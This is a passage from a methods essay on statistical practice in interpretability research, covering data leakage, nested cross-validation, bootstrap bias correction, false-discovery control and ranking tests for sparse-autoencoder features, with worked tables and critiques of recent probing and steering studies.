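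Neighbouring positions in a sequence can act as near-copies too. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) trained probes to read a slowly changing quantity from a model's activations. The median R² was 0.986 when test positions lay between training positions and only slightly lower, 0.976, on new sequences. For one process and model, however, R² was 0.88 on positions between training positions, 0.74 on new sequences, and 0.64 on a separate stretch of the same sequence.

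A leak between training and test data can also lower a score. The dataset in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) stores each example as a pair of near-identical rows with opposite labels. Under a random split, the other row in a test row's pair is often in the training data, so the probe predicts that row's label, which is wrong for the test row. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24% under the random split and 56% when both rows stayed on the same side of the split.

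The remedy is to decide what counts as one case before splitting the data, and to keep all of a case's paraphrases, translations and completions on the same side of the split. Mei and Ma grouped near-duplicate safety prompts before splitting and kept all the variants of a prompt together.

Choosing a layer can leak information from the test set even when the split is clean. Suppose researchers compare 32 layers on all their data, settle on layer 20, and only then set aside a test set. The test cases have already helped to pick the layer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* avoids this by choosing the layer within its grouped folds. However, it keeps an earlier choice between reading the last token and averaging over all tokens, which was made using folds that could put related problems in both the training and test data. Choosing between only two options can't inflate the score much. If they are equally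 good, the inflation is about half a standard error.

Test data can also leak through the grading rubric. Suppose researchers read the steered test completions, notice sarcastic praise that their rubric doesn't count as flattery, and broaden the rubric to include it. If steering produced the sarcasm, the new rubric will raise the measured flattery rate more for the steered model than for the controls. The new rubric may well be better, but the researchers wrote it partly in response to the test outputs. They should develop the rubric on completions from the selection data, and collect new test completions if they have to revise it later.

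Reusing the same held-out set can also make a method look better than it is, even if researchers see only the scores. Suppose a team has 100 held-out completions, half of them flattering, and 25 features that are useless for detecting flattery. Each feature will classify about 50% of the completions correctly, give or take 5 points. If the team uses only these scores to reverse every feature below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 25, the vote will be right on about 66% of these completions but only 50% of new ones. Revising a method after each test can overfit the held-out set in a similar way, though more slowly, so a team that does this should at least report how many times it used the set.

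### Attributions and effects from the same rows

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, took care to avoid such leaks. SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs by how much each input changes it, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. For a linear classifier, feature j's share on a given sentence is wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ), where wⱼ is the feature's weight, xⱼ is its activation on that sentence and x̄ⱼ is its average activation over reference sentences.

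The researchers split a set of film-review sentences three ways. They used 47,144 to train two sentiment classifiers on GPT-2's SAE features and to set the steering strength. They used another 10,102 as validation sentences, to tune the classifiers and narrow 32,768 features to 116, and reserved the last 10,103 for attributions and interventions. They acknowledge a small leak, because they measured the second classifier's accuracy on the validation sentences that had helped to choose its inputs. This affects the accuracy figure but not the interventions.

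The size of a feature's SHAP score only weakly predicted the size of its steering effect, with a rank correlation of 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the other classifier, a small neural network. For signed scores and effects, the correlations were slightly negative and not significant. On the neural network, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with one another fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods was again weak evidence that their scores would predict the effects of steering.

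After correction for multiple tests, four of eight results for the linear classifier were significant, and two of seven for the neural network. Only two of the linear classifier's four are distinct, because SHAP and both gradient methods are mathematically identical on a linear classifier and give the same result. When the researchers repeated the analysis with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 tests was significant after correction. But a correlation over 20 features has a standard error of about 0.23, so those tests had little chance of detecting an effect of this size.

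The low correlations don't necessarily count against the attribution score in the OpenAI study. SHAP explains a separate classifier, while the interventions measure GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The classifier may rely on different features from GPT-2.

Xie and Al-Moubayed computed attributions and effects on the same held-out rows, and point out that they had fitted nothing on them. That rules out tuning, but chance can still enter both measurements. Write a feature's measured score as A + u and its measured effect as E + v, where u and v are errors due to the particular sentences. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, then

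Cov(A + u, E + v) = Cov(A, E) + Cov(u, v)

The last term is zero with separate rows but can be positive with shared rows, because a feature that happens to fire often in these sentences tends to get both a larger score and a larger ablation effect. The problem is most visible for single sentences, where ablating an inactive feature does nothing. For the linear classifier, the average single-sentence correlation between the sizes of SHAP scores and ablation effects was 0.41 across all features, but 0.20 among active features only.

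The main comparison averages over a thousand or more sentences, so the sampling noise shared by the scores and the measured effects should be small. This noise would also tend to raise the correlations, so it can't explain why they are low. A high correlation from a few dozen shared prompts would be harder to trust. Using the same rows for scores and effects is appropriate for testing whether a score explains what the model did on those sentences. To test whether a ranking will work on new sentences, researchers can compute it on half of the held-out rows and measure effects on the other half.

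### Splitting a small set, and cross-fitting

When there are few cases, splitting them makes both selection and testing less reliable. If a method's quality varies across behaviours with a standard deviation of 0.15, testing it on six behaviours gives a 95% interval of about ±0.16. If three of the six are used for selection, testing on the other three gives an interval of ±0.37.

Mei and Ma measured this trade-off by dividing their 15 variants in different ways. Their reliability measure was 0.77 with three variants for selection and twelve for testing, 0.80 with five and ten, 0.71 with eight and seven, and 0.68 with ten and five. Using more variants for selection made the chosen features more similar from one split to the next, but left too few for stable test results. The best division will differ between studies, but this result suggests that using most of the variants for selection isn't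 always best.

Cross-fitting recovers much of the loss by letting the parts swap roles. Divide the cases into equal parts A and B. Select features F_A using A and measure their quality on B, then select F_B using B and measure their quality on A. The estimate is

½ × [quality of F_A on B + quality of F_B on A]

Every case is used for testing, but only on features it did not help select. With more parts, each part takes a turn as the test set while the others are used to select features. If each part is one behaviour, this is leave-one-behaviour-out testing. Mei and Ma rotated their three realisations similarly, but selected features on one and tested them on the other two each time. The features kept their direction in 94.0%, 95.7% and 95.9% of cases.

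The estimate describes the selection procedure, since F_A and F_B may contain different features. Researchers normally make their final list from all the data, so no held-out case has tested it. That list should usually be at least as good as those made from parts of the data, because it uses more data. The scores are also not independent. With six behaviours left out one at a time, any two selections share four of their five behaviours, so an error bar that assumes independence can be too narrow.

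Cross-fitting doesn't change the level of the test either. If the ten parts are sets of prompts, the score still measures only how well the method does on new prompts. Cross-fitting also leaves no data untouched, so once a team revises its method in response to the score, every case has influenced the revision. A team that can spare a behaviour or two may do better to keep them out of the rotation until the end, although so few can reveal only a large failure.

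## Choosing a method without using up the test

Researchers with five or six behaviours usually want to use them both to choose a configuration and to show how well it works. If they use the same scores for both, the chosen configuration's score is inflated, because it was selected for being high. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues, 2014) credits the statistician Mervyn Stone with being the first to separate the two uses clearly, as "cross-validatory choice" and "cross-validatory assessment". Nested selection uses the same data for both by holding out each behaviour in turn and repeating the whole choice without it.

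### Nested leave-one-behaviour-out

With B behaviours and a list of configurations, the procedure is as follows.

1. Set aside behaviour i, with all its prompts, paraphrases and completions.
2. For each remaining behaviour j, measure the quality of every configuration on j. If a configuration learns anything from other behaviours, let it learn only from those that are neither i nor j.
3. Average each configuration's quality over the remaining behaviours and choose the configuration with the highest average.
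4. Let the chosen configuration learn from every behaviour except i, and measure its quality on i.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for every behaviour, and average the B scores from step 4. This average is the nested estimate.
6. To get a configuration for future use, run steps 2 and 3 once more with no behaviour set aside.

Steps 2 and 3 must include every choice that the data influenced, even those researchers make by eye, such as dropping two layers that did badly across all the behaviours. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) describes an unusually strict safeguard. The researchers ran nested cross-validation on half of their 4,242 cases, and will run it on the other half only after they have answered the reviewers and settled every modelling decision. Few interpretability teams have enough behaviours to set half of them aside, but any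 team can list its configurations before it computes a score.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns that nested cross-validation cannot fix a split that leaks information. A study that includes both flattery and excessive agreement should therefore hold them out together, so that neither is used to choose a method that is then tested on the other.

The procedure can take a lot of computation when configurations learn across behaviours, for example by fitting a correction to the attribution scores. With six behaviours and 36 configurations, step 2 takes 6 × 5 × 36 = 1,080 fits. Half of these are duplicates, because setting aside flattery and then hostility leaves the same four behaviours as setting aside hostility and then flattery.

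Most of the configurations discussed so far don't use data from one behaviour to rank features for another. For example, "layer 20, mean over tokens, top 100" produces its flattery ranking from flattery data alone, so the quality of that ranking doesn't depend on which other behaviours are in the study. Researchers therefore need to measure each configuration only once on each behaviour, and can calculate everything else from the resulting table of scores.

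### A worked table

Suppose three configurations have these rank correlations between attribution scores and measured effects.

| Configuration | Flattery | False health advice | Evasiveness | Hostility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A team that picks the method with the best average will choose A and report 0.45. In the nested procedure, the team chooses a method four times, each time using three behaviours.

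| Behaviour left out | Average of A on the rest | Average of B | Average of C | Choice | Its score on the behaviour left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.40 | B | 0.30 |
| False health advice | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.42 | A | 0.40 |
| Evasiveness | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.38 | B | 0.20 |
| Hostility | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | A | 0.30 |

The nested estimate is the average of the last column, 0.30. A team that had chosen C before seeing any of these scores would have reported 0.40, without needing a correction. C has the lowest average in the table, but it would have done better on the left-out behaviours than the configurations the search picked.

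As with cross-fitting, the 0.30 measures the procedure of choosing the configuration with the highest average on three behaviours, not configuration A or the feature lists it produces. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis (2018), in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation*, note that students often ask which fold's model to keep, and the answer is none of them. Likewise, B's two wins in the four rounds are no reason to use it.

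Each round chooses a method using one behaviour fewer than the final choice does, so the nested estimate should be slightly pessimistic on average. The effect is small with 14 behaviours. With two, each choice would rest on a single behaviour, and the estimate would be weak evidence about a choice based on both.

### Noise in both directions

A nested estimate of 0.30 is suspiciously low. Picking one of the three configurations at random would average 0.43 on these behaviours, and a search should not normally do worse than that.

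This happens because A and B score nearly the same overall. B does badly on flattery, so leaving out flattery raises B's average, and B is chosen for the round in which flattery is the test. The same happens with evasiveness. A is chosen for the rounds that test behaviours that suit B. When two configurations are nearly level overall and good at different things, leaving out one behaviour tends to favour the configuration that does worse on it.

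The opposite error can occur when one configuration is far ahead. If A had scored 0.15 higher on every behaviour, it would have won all four rounds, and the nested estimate and the ordinary average would both have been 0.60. That estimate would be correct if A really were that good, but nesting would not have corrected it at all if A had just been lucky on these four behaviours.

Errors in the nested estimate average out over many studies, because the held-out behaviour never influences the choice that it tests, but the estimate from a single study can still be too high or too low. Suppose two configurations are equally good, with independent normal scores that have a standard deviation of 0.15 across behaviours. With four behaviours, the nested estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, compared with 0.075 for a configuration fixed in advance. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites an empirical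 study of small-sample classification that found the same trade-off, in which nesting removed the inflation but increased the variance.

Krstajic and colleagues recommend repeating nested cross-validation with many random splits, 50 in their own work, and reporting the lowest and highest results as well as the mean. They found that the result of a single nested cross-validation can change substantially with the split. Leaving out one behaviour at a time involves no random split, so repeating it would give 0.30 again. Researchers can instead leave out two behaviours at a time. There are six ways to choose a method on two of the table's behaviours and test it on the other two, and the results average 0.38. Both estimates are legitimate and come from the same twelve numbers, so even the first decimal place of either is not very reliable.

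### Tuning on pure noise

*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) is the standard demonstration of the bias that nesting corrects. For each simulation, Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples, 20 in each of two classes, and 6,000 simulated gene measurements. The measurements were random numbers with the same distribution in both classes, so no classifier could do better than 50% accuracy on new samples.

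Varma and Simon tuned two kinds of classifier on this noise. The first, shrunken centroids, assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average, after pulling the two averages toward each other by an amount the researcher chooses. The second, a support vector machine, has two values to tune. For each dataset, they tried many settings, estimated the error of each by cross-validation, and kept the setting with the lowest estimate. They then trained the classifier with that setting on all 40 samples and tested it on 20,000 new ones.

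The lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine, but the true error of the selected classifiers averaged 50.0% for both methods. For more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low. The cross-validation was sound, and the underestimates came entirely from reporting the lowest error.

They then put the tuning inside an outer loop that left out one sample at a time. For shrunken centroids on noise, the nested error estimate averaged 54.2%. They also tested the support vector machine on data in which ten of the 6,000 genes differed between the classes. The nested estimate was 35.3%, and the true error was 32.0%.

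Varma and Simon attribute both of these gaps to the outer loop's having 39 training samples instead of 40. That may explain the second gap but not the first, since one more sample of noise can't improve a classifier. A more likely cause is that leaving out a sample puts its class at a disadvantage. That class then has 19 samples against 20, so its average is slightly noisier, and in 6,000 dimensions a noisier average lies further from a typical new sample. The classifier therefore leans toward the other class, which is wrong. In an extreme example from Tsamardinos and colleagues, with 50 samples in each class, a classifier that always predicts the majority class of its training data is wrong on every left-out sample. A similar effect occurs when A and B are nearly tied, since removing a case pushes the choice away from whichever suits that case.

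So nesting changed the estimate from 12 points too optimistic to 4 points too pessimistic. That is a large improvement, but Varma and Simon's description of the estimate as "almost unbiased" is a little generous for this example.

### A bootstrap correction

Tsamardinos and colleagues' bootstrap bias corrected cross-validation (BBC-CV) needs less compute. It starts from scores the researchers already have, in a table with one row per case and one column per configuration. Each score must be for a case that wasn't used to fit that configuration.

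1. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Find the configuration with the best average on the drawn rows.
3. Average that configuration's scores on the rows that were not drawn.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and average the results of step 3.

This repeatedly simulates choosing a winner and checks each winner on cases not used to choose it. Nothing has to be refitted. The spread of the results from step 3 also gives a confidence interval, for example from the 25th to the 975th of 1,000 sorted values. The researchers still use the configuration with the best average on all the data, and report the corrected estimate next to it.

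For a claim about new behaviours, each row has to represent one behaviour, not one prompt. Tsamardinos and colleagues make the related point that each draw must include all the repeated predictions for a case or none of them.

Drawing four behaviours with replacement from the four available gives 256 equally likely ordered draws. In 24 of them every behaviour appears once, which leaves none to test on. For the worked table, averaging over the other 232 draws gives about 0.35, between the two nested estimates. This estimate should be somewhat pessimistic, because a draw contains only 2.7 different behaviours on average, so the simulated choices use less information than the real choice.

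In simulations with 20 to 1,000 cases and 50 to 2,000 configurations, the winning configuration's uncorrected accuracy was up to 0.17 too high. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased, and BBC-CV's estimates were lower than its estimates by 0.013 on average and by 0.034 at most, in a simulation with 20 cases. Tsamardinos and colleagues also tried 610 configurations on samples from nine real datasets, where both methods had low bias, though the amount varied by dataset. They did not test samples as small as four or six cases, so BBC-CV's accuracy for a typical interpretability study is unknown.

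Tibshirani and Tibshirani had earlier proposed a simpler correction, which compares the overall winner with the best configuration on each part of the data. In the worked table, the best scores on the four behaviours average 0.59, which is 0.14 above A's average, so the corrected estimate is 0.45 − 0.14 = 0.31. That looks reasonable here, but with many configurations and only one case per part, some configuration will do very well on each case by luck, and the correction becomes far too large. Tsamardinos and colleagues advise against it for small samples.

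BBC-CV saves substantial compute over nesting only if the configurations learn across behaviours. In that case, six behaviours and 36 configurations take 217 fits with BBC-CV and 1,303 with nesting, by the formulas of Tsamardinos and colleagues, which count duplicate fits separately. Otherwise, both methods are arithmetic on the same table and take seconds, so it makes sense to compute both. A large gap between their estimates is a sign that the choice is unstable.

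### How recent studies choose layers and settings

Interpretability researchers have begun to keep the choice of method separate from the test, though usually by splitting prompts or random seeds. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) studied deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each behaviour, they compared all 32 layers and chose one for detection by five-fold cross-validation on the training data alone, keeping matched pairs of examples together. They then tested the probes on separate datasets with different kinds of examples, so the choice of layer could not inflate those results.

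A choice can be free of this bias and still be poorly informed. For deception, cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. These scores hardly distinguished the ten layers, and Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 because their rule was to take the earliest of the best. On the new datasets combined, no probe scored above 0.722. Another layer might have done much better there, but the training data were too easy to show it.

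Bajwa and Poesio also point out a mild bias in their comparison of methods. They selected layers using only directions computed as the difference between the average activations with and without the behaviour, then tested directions from logistic regression at the same layers. The difference in averages gave better steering results for deception and high stakes by their main measure, and the choice of layers may have helped it a little. Selecting layers separately for each method on the training data would remove this advantage.

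In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 3 models read nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one sentence, and asked the models which sentence had been altered. They tried adding the vector at five layers and five strengths. They chose the combination with the highest accuracy on two random seeds and measured its accuracy on a third, rotating the seeds so that each was held out once.

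In the fully pretrained 32-billion-parameter model, all three rotations picked layer 0 at strength 4, where the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 37.7% at layer 6 and the same strength. When one setting leads by this much, searching for the best one inflates its score only a little. Rubin and colleagues caution, however, that the three held-out scores are not independent experiments, because the selections share seeds. The seeds also vary only the passages and the added vectors, and individual sentences can recur, so the result applies to new passages of the same kind in the same model.

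In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a comparison between families of methods. They assembled 113 datasets, with tasks such as spotting front-page headlines, to test whether SAE features help to classify text from a model's activations. Choosing the best of many SAE probes by test score and comparing it with a baseline would favour SAEs because so many probes had been tried.

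Their alternative, the "quiver of arrows", imitates a practitioner who has several methods and has to choose one before seeing the test data. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of baseline classifier, let validation data choose among them, and recorded the test score of the choice. They then added SAE probes to the set and repeated the process. The change in the test score is what SAEs are worth to that practitioner:

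gain = test score of the method chosen with SAE probes available − test score of the method chosen without them

Adding a method to the candidates can lower test performance, because the new method can score best on validation data by luck and then do worse on the test than the method it displaced. With plentiful, balanced data, SAE probes scored best on validation for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including them slightly lowered average test performance. With scarce or imbalanced training data, they scored best on validation for up to 40 datasets, but including them still produced no meaningful average gain on the test.

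Kantamneni and colleagues report that SAE probes also did worse in a direct comparison of test scores, without the quiver, so choosing probes on validation data does not explain the negative result. They acknowledge that this selection step could have been unfair to SAEs, since each added probe is another chance to choose badly. They also broke ties in favour of SAE probes, and with very few training examples many methods tied at a perfect validation score. The one use of test data they admit, to decide which SAEs and how many features to use, would if anything have favoured SAEs.

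The choice of layer may instead have favoured the baselines. The main experiments used layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a forum post about the paper, argued that a concept might be spread over many features at that layer but captured by a few at another. Baselines can combine many weak signals, so a bad layer would hurt them less than it would hurt a probe limited to a few features. The commenter suggested adding each method at several layers to the quiver of methods. A reply agreed in principle but doubted that it would make a big difference. Testing this would be a simple extension of the design and would give better evidence than the argument alone.

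The baselines need as thorough a search as the favoured method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a follow-up on 60 datasets in which SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when they used each feature's value at the last token, and on 19.6% when they used its maximum over all tokens. The baseline still used only the last token. When the researchers let it combine tokens too, and used validation data to choose between the versions of each method, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. Clean held-out data would not have exposed this problem, because the 19.6% was measured correctly but the comparison was unequal.

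### A test of nesting that left out the maximum

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether an answer is correct. The probes first compress the activations to a few dimensions, and the researchers had to choose how many. To check whether this choice had inflated their results, they compared nested with standard cross-validation on two models. The standard score was 0.005 higher for Qwen2-7B (0.910 against 0.905) and 0.026 lower for GPT-2-Large (0.761 against 0.788, with the difference calculated before rounding). They concluded that selection does not inflate performance, from which a reader might infer that nesting is hardly worth the trouble.

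But the standard score in this comparison came from a probe fixed at eight dimensions, so selection could not have inflated it. The comparison measures whether searching for a dimension does better than always using eight. For GPT-2-Large it did, because eight is a poor choice for that model. The negative difference therefore does not show that standard cross-validation is conservative, as Cho and colleagues claim.

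The right comparison is between the nested score and the best score in the search. Another table in the paper's appendix gives scores for one, five and eight dimensions, and the eight-dimension scores match those in the nesting test. Five dimensions scored highest of the three on both models, with 0.916 and 0.786. Subtracting the nested scores gives +0.011 and −0.002. The full search covered ten settings, and the best of ten can't be lower than the best of these three, so the true differences may be somewhat larger.

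The conclusion is therefore probably about right for the number of dimensions, even though the original comparison could not support it. There were 817 questions, only ten options, and much overlap between a probe with five dimensions and one with six. Choosing among dozens of configurations on six behaviours is far harder, so the result does not justify skipping nesting there.

It is less clear whether the check covered the choice of layer. Cho and colleagues write in the main text that the inner loop chose both layer and dimension, but their appendix lists only dimensions as searched, and the models have up to 48 layers. The outer loop also held out questions from only one dataset. Probes trained on that dataset alone had average scores between 0.39 and 0.66 on three others, where guessing gives 0.50, and nesting within the first dataset could not have revealed this.

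Researchers can measure the optimism directly by running both protocols on the same folds and reporting the winning method's score from each. *A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS* (2026), an astronomy study with 364 samples, uses this design to check how much choosing when to stop training had inflated its classifier's score.

### When to fix one configuration beforehand

Nesting makes the estimate less biased, but it does not help the search find a better configuration. With few behaviours, it may be better not to search.

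Suppose the true qualities of the candidate configurations have a standard deviation of t, and the average score of each has a standard error of s. Let m be the expected maximum of that many standard normal variables, which is 2.12 for 36 candidates. The winner will appear to be better than the average candidate by m√(t² + s²). Only a share t²/(t² + s²) of this lead is real, by the same shrinkage formula that applies to features, so

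expected true lead of the winner = m × t² / √(t² + s²)

In the earlier example of 36 configurations and six behaviours, s was 0.061. If the candidates really differ by only t = 0.03, the winner will appear to lead the average candidate by 0.14, but its true lead will be about 0.03. A default just one standard deviation better than the average candidate would do equally well without a search. If the candidates differ by t = 0.10, the true lead is 0.18, and the default would have to be among the best few per cent of candidates to match it.

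Fixing the configuration is better than searching for one when the candidates are all similar in quality and the researcher has an independent reason to prefer one of them, such as a recipe that worked in earlier studies or results on behaviours outside the test. It also simplifies the test, since every behaviour can then count toward a single score that needs no correction. In a separate experiment on randomly initialized networks, Rubin and colleagues decided in advance which layer their probe would read, so readers don't have to wonder how many layers they tried. At the largest strength, the probe located the altered sentence 31.5% of the time, compared with 11.5% when they had altered nothing.

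Fixing a configuration is hard to justify when results vary greatly between configurations. If Rubin and colleagues had fixed the injection at layer 6 in the pretrained model, they would have measured 37.7% and might have concluded that the model was bad at the task. Results often vary this much between layers, but may vary less between two rules for averaging over tokens. A team can therefore search over the one or two choices that matter most and fix the rest, which leaves perhaps four candidates instead of 36 and lowers m from 2.12 to 1.03.

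A team can also fix a rule instead of a value. Bajwa and Poesio's layers differ between behaviours, but the same rule always picks them, using only the training data for the behaviour in question. Such a rule is a single configuration, however many layers it tries, so scores on new behaviours need no correction for choosing among configurations. This holds only if the team chooses the rule before seeing those scores. In the worked table, C's scores vary the least across behaviours. A team that saw this and then made steadiness its criterion would have searched over criteria as well, so the 0.40 it reported for C would no longer be the score of a configuration fixed in advance.

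## Which positions in a ranking can be trusted

A reader of OpenAI's list of 100 features for emergent misalignment might conclude that the top feature, "provocative", affects the behaviour, that the listed features have the 100 largest effects, or that the effects shrink down the list. These conclusions need very different amounts of evidence. Suppose three features change a behaviour by 21, 20 and 19 percentage points and all the others have no effect. A small experiment can show that each of the three has an effect and that they are the top three. Ordering them correctly takes several hundred times as much data, because neighbouring effects differ by only 1 point, while each effect differs from zero by about 20.

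### Testing thousands of features for an effect

A test at the 5% level passes one in 20 useless features, so it would pass about 100,000 out of 2 million. The Bonferroni correction divides the level, α, by the number of features, M. The chance that any useless feature passes is then at most M × α/M = α, however the features are correlated.

This makes the test much stricter. Even a perfect record on n pairs of completions gives a one-sided sign-test p-value of 0.5ⁿ, so a feature can pass only if 0.5ⁿ ≤ α/M, which means

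n ≥ log₂(M/α)

For an SAE with 16,384 features and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 18.3, so the test needs at least 19 pairs. For 2 million features, it needs at least 26 pairs.

OpenAI's 35 and 148 pairs are both above that minimum. If the 35 pairs are independent, a feature passes if it has the predicted sign on at least 33 of them. When the signs come from attribution scores, passing shows only that the estimated effect is consistent, so the feature still needs an intervention test. Researchers can usually collect enough pairs to test a claim about prompts.

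For a claim about behaviours in general, each behaviour counts once, and the same formula limits how many features researchers can test. With 14 behaviours, M can be at most 0.05 × 2¹⁴, or 819 features. With five, it can be at most 1.6, so they can test only one feature, which they must choose in advance. The provocative feature is already known, so five new behaviours could be enough to test it. Testing all 100 features on the list would take at least 11 behaviours.

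A t-test also uses the sizes of the effects and can give smaller p-values. But at thresholds this strict, it relies on the effects following a normal distribution far into the tails, which five numbers are too few to check.

### Accepting some false discoveries

Bonferroni protects against even one false positive, which is more than most researchers need from a list of leads. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. To keep it below q, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

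p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ i × q/M

and accepts the first i features. The reasoning is that a threshold of p lets through about M × p useless features, which is an acceptable number if it is at most a share q of all those that pass.

This helps when many features have effects, but it can't make up for having few behaviours. With 16,384 features and 14 behaviours, about one useless feature will win on all 14 by luck. At q = 0.05, the procedure therefore accepts features with this perfect record only if there are at least 20 of them. With five behaviours, about 512 useless features would have perfect records, and the procedure would accept no features unless at least 10,240 had perfect records.

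The usual guarantee for this procedure assumes that the p-values are independent or positively dependent in a particular way. *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) argues that SAE features probably depend on one another in more complicated ways, and proposes a method that estimates the correlations from the data.

Carlson's example uses 1,033 survey answers about why another person joined a campaign against defunding the police. The original experiment varied whether a tweet suggested that an article had influenced the person's decision. Carlson ran the answers through an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and tested whether each of 12,005 features appeared more often in one group than in the other.

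To set the threshold, the method multiplies each answer's deviations from the average by a random number, using the same number for all features to preserve the correlations between them. It then recomputes every test statistic and records the largest. It repeats this 10,000 times and sets the threshold at the value that the largest statistic exceeded in only 5% of repetitions. Two features passed this threshold. Carlson then used the fifth-largest statistic instead of the largest, which keeps the chance of five or more false discoveries below 5%, and 11 features passed.

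Allowing for correlation seems to have made little difference under the strict rule. A plain Bonferroni threshold for 12,005 two-sided tests is about 4.6 standard errors, and the same two features pass it, with statistics of 5.0 and 4.8; the next highest is 4.3. The other nine discoveries came from tolerating more errors, and up to four of the 11 could be false without breaking the guarantee. Several also respond to much the same thing, mentions of an article.

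The guarantee holds only for large samples. With p features and n answers, the theory requires (log pn)⁵/n to be small, and here it is about 1,100. Conditions like this are often stricter than necessary, but a team with 35 pairs of completions would have little reason to rely on the theory.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the false discovery rate without p-values. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to SAE features by giving each feature a fake copy and testing whether the original predicted a label better than the copy did.

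The copies have to meet two conditions. Swapping any features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the originals and copies unchanged, and the copies must contain no information about the label beyond what the originals contain. For a single normally distributed feature x with mean zero and variance 1, a suitable copy is

x̃ = (1 − s)x + √(2s − s²) × ε

where ε is fresh random noise. The copy also has variance 1, and its correlation with the original is 1 − s. For many features, the construction uses their whole covariance matrix, so that each copy is correlated with the other features just as its original is.

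Enkhbayar then fits one classifier to the originals and copies together. If β and β̃ are the weights on a feature and its copy, the feature's statistic is

W = |β| − |β̃|

For a useless feature, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W ≤ −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W ≥ t. The selection threshold is the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

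If 30 features are at or above t and two are at or below −t, the ratio is (1 + 2)/30, which just meets q = 0.1. Because of the added 1, the method selects either no features or at least ten when q = 0.1.

The test used 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and an SAE with 32,768 features on the small model Pythia-70M. Estimating the covariance matrix requires more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active features. This step ignored the labels, so it doesn't make false discoveries more likely, but it may have removed rare features that matter. At q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features.

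The assumptions are hard to defend for SAE features. The copies are Gaussian, although Enkhbayar writes at one point that the approach does not assume normality. One of the top features is active on only 5.2% of the sentences and zero on the rest, while a Gaussian copy of it is almost never exactly zero. Swapping the two therefore changes the joint distribution, and a useless feature's W may not be equally likely to be positive or negative. The 10% limit might still hold roughly, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

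Correlated features are harder to distinguish from their knockoff copies. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, s can't exceed 0.2 in this construction, so each copy has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original. Enkhbayar uses one s for all 512 features, so a single pair of near-duplicates makes every feature harder to distinguish from its copy. Knockoffs also measure what a feature adds to all the others. If two near-duplicates both track sentiment, each adds little to the other, and the method may select neither.

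Some of the paper's conclusions go further than the method allows. Enkhbayar says that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but the method guarantees that rate only on average over many repetitions, so the share in this list could be higher. He also treats the 383 rejected features as noise, although failing the test may only mean that the signal was too weak to detect. He describes features with strongly negative W as misleading, but useless features are expected to produce such values by chance. He acknowledges that the selected features are only associated with the label and may have no causal effect.

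### Testing the order and the top k

A feature can pass all these tests and still be in the wrong place in the ranking. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test the places directly. They assume that the scores have independent normal errors with known variances. To check whether the top feature really has the highest true score, they compare it with every other feature, taking into account that they chose it for coming first. Usually the runner-up is the hardest to rule out. The test then comes down to whether

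(x₁ − x₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) > 1.96

for α = 0.05, where x₁ and x₂ are the two highest scores and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard errors.

The threshold doesn't grow with the number of features, as it would under a Bonferroni correction, because the top-ranked feature has to win every comparison. Each added feature is another comparison it could lose. Bonferroni is meant for searches for any feature with an effect, where each added feature makes a false positive more likely.

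To test the order, the procedure compares the first feature with all the others, then the second with all those below it, and so on, stopping at the first failure. To test the set of top k features, researchers fix k in advance and compare each feature in the set with each one outside it, ignoring the order within the set.

Suppose steering with five features changes a behaviour by the following amounts, each with a standard error of 2 points.

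| Feature | Measured effect (points) | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 |
| B | 22 | 2 to 3 |
| C | 20 | 2 to 3 |
| D | 12 | 4 to 5 |
| E | 11 | 4 to 5 |

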